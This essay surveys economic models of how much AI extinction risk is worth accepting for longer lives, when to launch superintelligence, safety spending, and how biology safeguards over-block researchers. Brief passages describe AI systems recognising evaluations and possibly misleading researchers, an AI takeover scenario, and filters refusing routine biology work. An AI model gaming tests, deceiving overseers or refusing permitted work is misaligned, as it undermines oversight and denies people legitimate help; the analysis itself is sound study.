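Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch. If humanity survives, growth is 10% a year from then on instead of 2%, and the death rate may fall from 1% a year to 0.5%. Jones reasons that an AI able to speed up growth that much might also cure cancer and heart disease. He adds up the value of everyone's future years, giving later years less weight, and finds the risk at which launching the AI is as good as never launching it.

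The weight on future years falls by 2% a year, 1% from discounting and 1% from deaths. If γ is 2, the future without AI is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. The first term is the value of being infinitely rich for ever, and the second is what people lose by not being that rich, which shrinks as the economy grows. With 10% growth, the total is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If the death rate also halves, the total rises to 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458, and the acceptable risk to 29.0%.

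Jones also considers an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Unless people have very little risk aversion, longer lives justify far more extinction risk than any amount of money does. With risk aversion (γ) at 2, going from 10% growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24 points.

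Jones explains this by saying that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Each extra dollar is worth less than the last, but in his model each extra year of life is worth as much as the one before. If a person has a yearly chance m of dying from ordinary causes and δ of dying because of AI, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ+m)T). Only the sum of the two risks matters, so an AI that removed a 1% yearly risk of death from disease and added a 1% yearly risk of extinction would leave each person's chance of survival unchanged.

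### Why caring about the future can raise the acceptable risk

When AI brings only wealth, people in Jones's model who care more about future generations accept less risk of extinction, as one might expect. Discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk for infinite wealth from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2. But when AI also halves the death rate, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%.

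Jones picks a discount rate that makes the weight on future years shrink by 0.55% a year without AI and by only 0.05% with it. A constant yearly benefit is worth 11 times as much in total when its weight shrinks 11 times more slowly. Taking the extinction risk is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of survival is better than about one in 11.

This result depends on the assumption that people have children at the same rate at every age, so longer lives make the population grow faster for ever. In reality, extra years after the age of 80 would not do that. Jones is aware of the problem and offers a simpler example, in which the same number of people are born each year, everyone lives to the same age and nobody discounts the future. Doubling the lifespan then doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept a risk of up to 50%,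 which is still huge but much less than 91%.

Even in the simpler example, the whole benefit comes from having more people alive at once. If people lived twice as long but had half as many children, the population would be no larger, so the planner's total would not rise and the acceptable risk would be zero. Most people would still prefer to live twice as long, which suggests that the planner's total leaves out part of what they want from medicine.

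harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, shows how much depends on the value of extra people. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year and each additional person counts fully, the acceptable risk is 52%. If additional people count for less as the population grows, it falls to 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly their value declines.

Houlden points out an even stranger result in the first model. If running the AI made the population grow by 1% a year and carried a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the two would cancel out, and society should keep running it for the sake of growth alone. Extinction would eventually become almost certain, but in the calculation, the ever larger population in the unlikely event of survival would make up for that risk.

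### What changes if people age

The second model also assumes that a 90-year-old is as likely to survive the year as a 20-year-old. Halving the model's 1% annual death rate therefore doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Real death rates rise with age, so halving them would add only about eight years.

In Jones's simpler example, the acceptable risk is 1 − (old life expectancy ÷ new life expectancy). The table applies this formula to his assumption and to some of the gains in the previous section.

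| Change | Life expectancy in years | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| No more deaths from cancer | 80 to 83 | 3.6% |
| No more deaths from cancer, heart disease or stroke (Japanese men) | 81.4 to 87.2 | 6.7% |
| Death rates halved at every age | 80 to 88 | 9.1% |
| Death rates cut by 95% at every age | 80 to 115 | 30% |
| Lifespan doubled, as Amodei forecasts | 75 to 150 | 50% |
| Jones's halving of a constant death rate | 100 to 200 | 50% |

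The acceptable risk falls similarly in the fuller model if AI raises life expectancy from 100 years to 108 instead of 200. With 10% growth, it falls from 29.0% to about 8.5% when γ is 2, and from 26.5% to about 5.5% when γ is 3.

Jones bases his scenario of a halved death rate on cures for cancer and heart disease, but a gain of 100 years would require something close to a cure for ageing. His high figures therefore support taking large risks for an AI that could slow or reverse ageing, but give much less support to taking such risks to cure the main diseases one by one.

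The difference matters at the levels of risk that researchers expect. In a survey published by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2024, more than 2,500 AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% or 10% for the existential risk from AI, depending on how the question was worded. Both estimates are far below Jones's 29%, but only the lower one is below 8.5%, so the decision to launch could depend on which estimate is used.

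The model also compares launching AI now with never launching it, and assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medical research would halve the death rate in 50 years anyway, AI would only bring that benefit forward. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk would then fall from 29% to about 20%, even with Jones's generous view of what halving the death rate achieves.

### Whether extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths

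Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because either way each person has a 10% chance of dying. He concedes that many people feel the two are different, and that counting extinction as worse would lower the acceptable risk.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives one reason why extinction might be worse than ordinary deaths: people can partly make up for their own deaths by having children. Suppose the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes is 1% and the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1%. A purely selfish person should discount the future by 1.1% a year, because either event would kill them. A family that replaces each member who dies should discount it by 0.1%, because only extinction can end the family.

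If medicine halved the ordinary death rate, the selfish person's discount rate would fall to 0.6%. The family's rate would stay at 0.1% if the family had fewer children and so stayed the same size. The family can therefore no longer weigh saved lives directly against extinction risk.

This is a good reason for thinking that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, because after separate deaths the survivors can carry on what the dead cared about, but not for thinking that separate deaths hardly matter. Parents with cancer want treatment even if they have several healthy children, and a child does not replace the years a parent loses. Growiec and Prettner also consider a view based on genes, in which a child only partly replaces a parent because it carries half of the parent's genes.

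### A far stricter answer

In a second paper, *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much lower figure than Jones. They imagine an AI that takes over the world's main decisions and raises growth to 30% a year. People become enormously rich if the AI shares human goals and die at once if it does not. With risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, a planner should accept an extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner should accept the takeover only if extinction came at least 196 years later.

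They leave longer lives out of these calculations. They acknowledge that an AI that reduced other dangers would be more attractive, but argue that the natural risk of extinction, from asteroids for example, is tiny compared with the risk from AI. This does not address Jones's argument, in which the benefit comes from preventing ordinary deaths. Disease and ageing kill close to 1% of people every year, far more than the yearly risk from asteroids.

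The 0.28% figure also depends on an extremely high value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones values it at six. If they had used six, the acceptable risk would have been about 16%. Their strict answer therefore comes mostly from how they set the value of life, so it is weak evidence that Jones is too lenient.

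With logarithmic utility, their implied value of a year of life is about 11 years of consumption, much closer to Jones's, and the acceptable risk rises to 45%. They calculate that people would then give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because, at 30% growth, the remaining eighth would match today's total consumption within seven years.

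### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A planner who would accept some risk of extinction in exchange for longer lives should also be willing to pay to reduce that risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much of its income society should spend on reducing the danger.

Jones starts from the same value of $10 million for an American life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual economic output per person, which is about $85,000. He also points to Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output, mostly by working less and going out less, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. Jones admits that this may not have been the right amount, so the comparison mainly shows that societies make large sacrifices to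 avoid small risks of death.

In the main version of the model, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of its output on safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones gives no weight to future generations here. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the recommended share of output to 29.5%.

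Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the cost of reducing it, the value of life and the time available. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% of output in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

The zeros follow from a rule that spending is worthwhile if and only if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's output would eliminate (0.5), the number of years (10), and the value of the lives that could be saved, measured in years of output (0.6). Here the product is 3. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3, and society should spend nothing. The same would be true if the risk were 1% but safety work were only a fifth as effective.

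A higher risk therefore calls for more spending, and doubling the risk to 2% raises the best share from 15.8% to 23.2%. Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom* reaches the opposite conclusion, that people who recognise a higher risk of extinction have less reason to invest in preventing it. In their model, the danger makes people impatient, so they value later benefits less. Jones considers a single danger that spending can reduce directly, which seems closer to the choice governments face over AI.

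The least certain number in Jones's calculation is how much safety the money would buy. He has no data on this and tries almost the whole range from useless to highly effective. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 and that about 400 people worked on AI alignment in 2022. Both numbers have surely grown since. But 1% of American output is roughly $290 billion a year, and a field that small could not have spent even a tenth of that effectively without first training many more researchers.

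## When to launch superintelligence, and whose lives count

Jones's model of longer lives compares launching AI now with never launching it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also considers launching later, when the AI may be safer but some of the people it could have saved will have died. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. In his models, these are the people alive today. The impersonal view also counts the lives of possible future people, who will never be born if humanity dies out. Bostrom used the impersonal view in a well-known earlier paper and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

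### Why a 97% risk can still raise life expectancy

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He estimates that people alive today have 40 years left on average, roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

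If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises average life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. The table shows how much the limit depends on the length and quality of life after a success.

| Average years left after a successful launch | Highest risk that does not lower life expectancy | Limit if each of those years is also twice as good |
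|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 42.6 | 6.1% | 53.1% |

The 60-year row is Bostrom's own example of a superintelligence that does not stop ageing. The last row uses a gain of 2.6 years, about what a cure for every cancer would add. Curing cancer would justify a risk of only about 6%, so most of the 97% depends on ending ageing. The last column shows a weakness in the method, which counts one year of doubled quality the same as two ordinary years. In the last row, this makes a 53% chance of immediate death acceptable in return for a life that is twice as good but only 2.6 years longer.

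A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the formula treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find such a plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable", because the simple model measures only average life expectancy. He added that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. His later models include more considerations, but they still treat a risk to everyone as no worse than the separate deaths of the same share of people.

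Other readers objected that he assumes rejuvenation and picked the figure of 1,400 years arbitrarily. He agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary and said he had used it to illustrate how life expectancy can rise even at high risk. Doubt about rejuvenation lowers the limit, but the limit stays high because even a small chance of a very long life adds many years to the average. If superintelligence had a 1% chance of ending ageing and would otherwise only cure cancer, people would live another 56 years on average after a safe launch, and the limit would be 29%.

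The simple model also has only two outcomes, a long life or immediate death. Bostrom notes that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, which would make launching it less dangerous than the formula assumes. Some of his critics fear outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, and counting these would lower the limit.

### How long to wait for safer AI

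Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. Suppose the risk is 50% today and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. In his model, 2.5% of people die each year from ordinary causes, which matches an average of 40 years left. Launching now would give each person a 50% chance of a very long life. After a year, the risk would be 45% and about 97.5% of people would still be alive, so waiting would be better because it would raise each person's chance to 0.975 × 0.55, or 53.6%.

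Once the risk has fallen to 15%, another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch from 85% to 86.5%. But some people would die during that year, so each person's overall chance of a very long life would fall to 84.3%. It is then better to launch. In general, people should wait until the risk has fallen to:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (0.0007), and r is how fast safety work reduces the risk (about 0.105 if it removes 10% a year). In this example p* is 18.6%, so people should wait 9.4 years and then launch, accepting an almost one in five chance that it kills everyone.

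The next table gives the best waiting times for different starting risks. Bostrom's published figure is 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% with 1% yearly progress, but a reader found that his formula gives 31.4 years.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
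| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, waiting a year reduces a 50% risk to 49.5%, which is too little to outweigh the deaths in the meantime. If research removes 90% a year, the risk falls from 50% to 5% in one year and 0.5% in two, so further delay soon has little risk left to remove. Intermediate rates justify the longest waits, because progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but takes many years.

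The model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 2.5% means about 200 million deaths in the first year, but only about 62 million people die each year, or less than 0.8% of the population. Bostrom's constant rate gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it puts too many deaths in the near future, since most people alive today are far from old age.

The error greatly affects the best time to launch. If the death rate stayed at its present level, the best wait with 10% yearly progress would rise from 9.4 years to about 20 for a starting risk of 50%, and from eight months to about 11 years for a starting risk of 20%. The correct wait in each case lies between the two figures, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they grow older. All of Bostrom's timing results use the 2.5% rate or start from it, so the launch times they give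 are probably too early, even on his own view of whose lives count.

### When distant years count for less

So far each year of life has counted equally, however far in the future it is. Many people care less about the distant future, and most would value ten extra years more in a short life than in one of 1,400 years. Bostrom adds these preferences one at a time. The table shows the effect when safety work removes 10% of the risk each year.

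| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Each year counts 3% less than the year before | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years also have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

If the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never, discounting the future by 3% a year cuts the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years of life are too distant to count for much. If superintelligence had only a 1% chance of ending ageing and would otherwise just cure cancer, discounting would cut the limit from 29% to about 3.5%. With discounting, it also hardly matters whether people would live for 1,400 years or a billion, as Bostrom pointed out to readers who found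 the 1,400 figure arbitrary.

The better life would be after launch, the stronger the case for launching sooner, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people would want the best chance of living to enjoy it, so they would still wait for safer AI if the risk was falling fast enough. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling 10% a year, an immediate launch is not optimal under Bostrom's formula when the risk is above 34%, however good life after launch would be.

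He uses a risk aversion (γ) of 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics, to represent the diminishing value of extra years. He observes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. A person with this level of risk aversion would also refuse that bet, but would accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a chance to double their remaining years. Many people would surely refuse even if the chance of death were far lower, and for them the best wait would be longer.

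### Speed first, then a short pause

Nobody can launch a superintelligence yet, and safety research may not advance at a steady rate. Researchers can study only weaker systems until a superintelligence exists. They can then test it under tight restrictions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore expects rapid progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns. In his main example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

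At those rates, a pause of 1.3 years nearly halves the risk, and pausing for another five years removes less than a quarter of the remaining risk. If the AI were ready today, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for a risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80%.

This pattern also explains why he favours reaching that stage quickly and pausing there, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the AI is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and safety work removes 5% of it each year until then. At the normal pace, the best plan is to pause for about nine months once the AI is ready, and the risk at launch is then 9.4%. If developers could build the AI at once and pause for 1.3 years, the risk would be 10.5%, but the launch would come nearly four and a half years sooner, and in his model that makes the faster route better.

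The strategy depends on the pause happening. In this example, the risk would be 20% if developers rushed to build the AI and launched it immediately, and 15.5% if they took five years to build it and then launched without a pause. Bostrom thinks a leading company could use its lead to pause, and he likes that such a pause would end by itself when competitors caught up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which might allow a pause of 3.6 months. A pause of 1.3 years would probably need an agreement among competitors or a government order.

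The burst of safety progress is also an assumption. An AI that is ready to launch might be harder to study than a weaker one, especially if it tried to mislead researchers. If safety progress did not speed up, there would be much less reason to hurry towards that stage.

Developers could use safety tests to decide whether to extend the pause. In another version of the model, they do not know how dangerous their AI is, and its starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. They test it each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 40% risk of catastrophe fails 40% of the time, so a pass is encouraging but proves little. Passing the first test would lower the average estimate of the risk from 40% to about 24%, and failing it would raise the estimate to about 64%.

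Safety tests can lengthen or shorten the pause before launch. In one of Bostrom's examples, they extend the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduce the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, they shorten the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because developers no longer delay safe systems as long as dangerous ones. People benefit on average in both cases if developers act on the results.

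The model assumes that an AI behaves the same way in a test as it would after launch. Current AI systems such as OpenAI's Astra often recognise when they are being tested. If a dangerous system passed by recognising the test, its developers would become more confident and launch it sooner than if they had not tested it at all.

### How better medicine buys time

Waiting longer for superintelligence makes more sense if people are less likely to die in the meantime. Suppose ordinary research or narrow AI slowed ageing enough to double the average remaining life from 40 years to 80. In Bostrom's basic model, with a starting risk of 50% and 10% yearly safety progress, the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to about 15. The risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to 10%.

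Bostrom tests a more extreme case in which medicine raises life expectancy to the full 1,400 years without superintelligence, just as the AI becomes ready. If the AI is ready now and its starting risk is 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people discount the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%. With a starting risk of 80% and the lower discount rate, the best pause is almost 34 years. People would still launch eventually, because he assumes superintelligence would also make their lives better.

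Because new treatments reach patients slowly, he thinks nearly superintelligent AI is less likely to cut death rates sharply than to raise them, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. If the death rate doubled when the AI became ready, the best pause for a starting risk of 20% would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months.

A LessWrong commenter complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance of a medical breakthrough, even though Bostrom admits that one could change the best launch date considerably. This is a fair criticism. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer delay worthwhile, and that AI short of superintelligence might help achieve it. He saw this as another reason to pause late, when more capable AI could already be helping doctors.

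### The old, the sick and the young

An average doesn't show how much the best launch date differs between people. With a starting risk of 50% and 10% yearly safety progress, launching now is best under Bostrom's formula for someone with five years left to live, since they would probably miss the treatments altogether if the launch were delayed. For someone with 60 years left, the best choice is to wait almost 13 years. People who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

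Many philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick are badly off and cannot wait for a safer one. He also finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger, because their life expectancy is so much lower.

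It is less clear that being old makes someone worse off, since an 80-year-old has already had more life than most 20-year-olds can be sure of. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived weaken a person's claim to treatment. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a drug that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it just for having lived ten fewer years.

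Bostrom takes more seriously what he calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On this view, superintelligence should come much later, because the young could lose the normal lifespan that the old have already had. He replies that people who find this view attractive may be thinking of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age, which superintelligence might cure.

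As evidence he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This shows that old people can value extra time highly, but it also counts against the assumption in most of his models that life after launch would be twice as good. Someone who would trade no more than one month in 12 regards a year of excellent health as at most about 9% better than a year in their current health, so nearly all of the assumed improvement would have to come from something other than health.

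Bostrom's models also assume that everyone would receive the treatments. If only a tenth of people did, the average remaining life after a success would be 176 years, and the simple formula would allow a risk of death of up to 77%. The other nine-tenths would face that risk for no benefit. He says his paper does not cover broader questions about who would gain from superintelligence.

### What people want besides a long life

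Most people also care about what happens to others. Bostrom concludes that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since caring about children favours a later launch and caring about parents favours an earlier one. But his conclusion covers only concern for people alive today. People may also want humanity to continue after they die, and Bostrom told his critics that he had left this wish for a separate analysis of existential risk.

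Häggström thinks the omission undermines Bostrom's analysis. He cares about future generations, and he expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. He argues that telling them they misunderstand their own interests would be paternalism with everyone's life at stake. His prediction is a guess, but Bostrom has no survey evidence against it. Bostrom takes his estimates of risk aversion from health economics, where researchers did not ask people whether they would risk humanity's survival.

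Häggström also points out that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström asks that a solid majority of the world's population consent before anyone launches a superintelligence. This objection would apply even if Bostrom's numbers were right.

Häggström is less fair about what the models recommend. He notes that in some of them, launching immediately is the best choice even at a 95% risk. This is true of the basic model when safety research makes no progress, but if Bostrom discounts the future by 3% a year in the same case, the best choice is never to launch.

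The two men also disagree about how people will use the paper. Häggström calls Bostrom's narrow perspective a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom argue for speed and then say he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström dreads the paper reaching policymakers. Bostrom says no policy follows from his analysis, but soon afterwards he advises moving quickly and pausing late.

Bostrom's abstract, which the blog Marginal Revolution posted in February 2026, opens with the surgery analogy and names the person-affecting view only in the next sentence. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying "on message". He also defended working out what a single moral view implies, as philosophers often do. That is a good reason to write such a paper, but he could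 easily have made the opening clearer.

### The impersonal view

More than twenty years earlier, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered the same kind of delay from the impersonal view. He argued that, with very advanced technology, the reachable part of the universe could support an enormous number of happy lives, so each year of delay in developing it means that a vast number of lives are never lived. He still concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, should put safety before speed.

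To illustrate his reasoning, suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years after a safe launch. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of that future, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, a hundredth of it. The cut would therefore be worth a delay of up to ten million years. If humanity could expect only a million years, the same cut would still be worth a delay of up to 10,000 years.

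*Astronomical waste*, an entry on a site about effective altruism, points out that people often use the phrase for the future that extinction would destroy. In the title of Bostrom's paper, it means what humanity loses by developing slowly. The difference matters because the loss from delay favours speed, while the loss from extinction, which Bostrom argues is far larger, favours caution.

The choice between the person-affecting and impersonal views can reverse the decision. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year. Under Bostrom's basic person-affecting model, it is best to launch now, which gives people alive today an average of 1,120 more years. Waiting a century would reduce the risk to 7.3%, but more than nine in ten people alive today would have died by then, and the average would fall to about 143 years. The impersonal view favours waiting,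 because the delay would raise humanity's chance of a long future from 80% to almost 93% and shorten that future by 100 years out of a billion.

The impersonal view does not always favour waiting, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder's model, which Bostrom summarises, weighs safety progress against these other dangers. It can use the same formula for p*, with the yearly chance of another existential catastrophe in place of the yearly death rate. In this example, the best wait is about 79 years if that chance is 0.1%, but humanity should launch now if it is 0.3%. Someone who thinks nuclear war or engineered diseases pose a serious threat, and that superintelligence would reduce it, could therefore favour speed on either view.

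### The best argument for each view

A strong argument for the person-affecting view is that death harms someone who exists. A woman who dies of cancer a year before the cure arrives loses decades that she wanted to live, whereas a person who is never conceived isn't there to lose anything. The impersonal view also makes the living almost irrelevant. If there could be 10²³ future people, a figure one LessWrong commenter used, the eight billion alive today are less than a ten-trillionth of the total. Almost any sacrifice of their lives would then be worthwhile if it made extinction slightly less likely.

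Barnett objects that people who reason this way don't weigh AI's harms against its benefits, as they would for housing, medicine or even war. They reply that only some choices put all future generations at risk. Whether developing AI is one of those choices depends partly on how likely it is to cause extinction, which is a question about AI rather than ethics.

A good test of the impersonal view is to imagine that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out a happy life. Nobody would die early, yet most people would surely call this a catastrophe. A critic of Bostrom's used this example on LessWrong and added that Bostrom's reasoning would have encouraged every earlier generation to bet humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. If one generation had taken the bet and lost, nobody alive today would have been born.

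Defenders of the person-affecting view can answer that mass infertility would be terrible for the people alive at the time, who want children and hope that what they value will outlast them. This is a good answer, but it creates a problem for Bostrom's models, which leave these wishes out. If the wishes make infertility a catastrophe, they also make extinction worse than the early deaths of eight billion people alone.

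Bostrom and his critics also disagree about how much weight societies give to future people. The critics pointed to climate policy and to plans for storing nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens and often leave debts to the next generation. Another commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people asked directly about human extinction did not regard it as uniquely bad. They might have answered differently if they had thought longer about what extinction would prevent, and none of this evidence shows which view is right.

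Bostrom suggests treating the person-affecting view as only one group in a "moral parliament", in which each plausible view has some influence on the decision. A reader of his paper tested how much difference it would make to give future generations a little influence. The reader reran the basic model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely.

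With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch rose from eight months to 11 years. People alive today would still expect about 1,008 more years of life on average, down from 1,120, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. If they were willing to give up half of their life expectancy, the wait would be at least 28 years in every case the reader examined. If safety research stops reducing the risk, people who accept these longer waits give up years of their own lives without benefiting future generations.

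## How safeguards on biology trade medical benefit against misuse

AI developers already face a smaller version of Bostrom's choice whenever a biologist asks a model for help, because much of the knowledge behind new medicines could also help someone make a weapon. Developers slow medical research if they block too much, but could help someone start a pandemic if they block too little.

### Why medicine and weapons share the same knowledge

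Captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, came from research on the parts of a snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses it to explain why harmful and beneficial requests can look alike. Researchers who want to weaken a virus for a vaccine need to know what makes it dangerous, as does someone who wants to make it more dangerous. A model that helps chemists avoid toxic molecules has to recognise them, and that ability would also help someone looking for a poison.

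Models can now answer many expert-level questions about this biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. But answering questions is easier than laboratory work, so the score does not show that a beginner with a chatbot could make a virus.

### When developers add safeguards

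Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the experts, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon as destructive as Covid-19.

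At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises filters on dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. At the higher threshold, it applies protections at least as strong to more kinds of requests. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company commits to this level of protection whatever its competitors do. Anthropic first adopted it in 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and described the decision as a precaution.

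OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has similar levels. If a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold at the point where a model would help people with low or moderate resources enough to raise expected harm on a severe scale. The company runs tests meant to detect when a model is approaching that threshold.

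Anthropic gives benefits the most formal role. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and its chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. But its policy gives no method for weighing benefits against risks, and does not require an estimate of how many patients might lose out when a filter blocks a researcher. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic discussed the benefits of operating as a frontier AI company in a different section from the biological risks.

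The test in OpenAI's framework is whether safeguards reduce the risk enough, not whether the benefits outweigh it. Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2024 that safeguards can slow innovation and reduce access. It said it wanted the best balance but did not explain how to find it. Benefits influence all three companies, but none of their frameworks weighs lives saved against lives at risk the way the economists' models do.

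### What the filters stop

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters blocked almost all biology questions. Small AI systems called classifiers check each request, and if one detects a restricted topic, a less capable Opus model answers instead. Anthropic deliberately made the filters too broad, because developing more precise ones would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers.

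Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that under 5% of sessions triggered any safeguard on average, but that average could hide a much higher rate among biologists. If 1% of sessions came from professional biologists and the filters stopped every one, the overall figure could still be below 5%.

In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology interruptions in its tests. The change mainly helped people with questions about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework, and doctors with clinical tasks. Anthropic hopes to cure most diseases, but it was still keeping its best public model out of much of that work. Fable 5 passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic advised against using Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology or drug development.

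Independent tests suggest that many filters react to alarming words more than to danger. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of models and software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a snake toxin, much as researchers do when developing antivenoms. One hazardous task was to help produce a protein that only an attached file revealed to be toxic.

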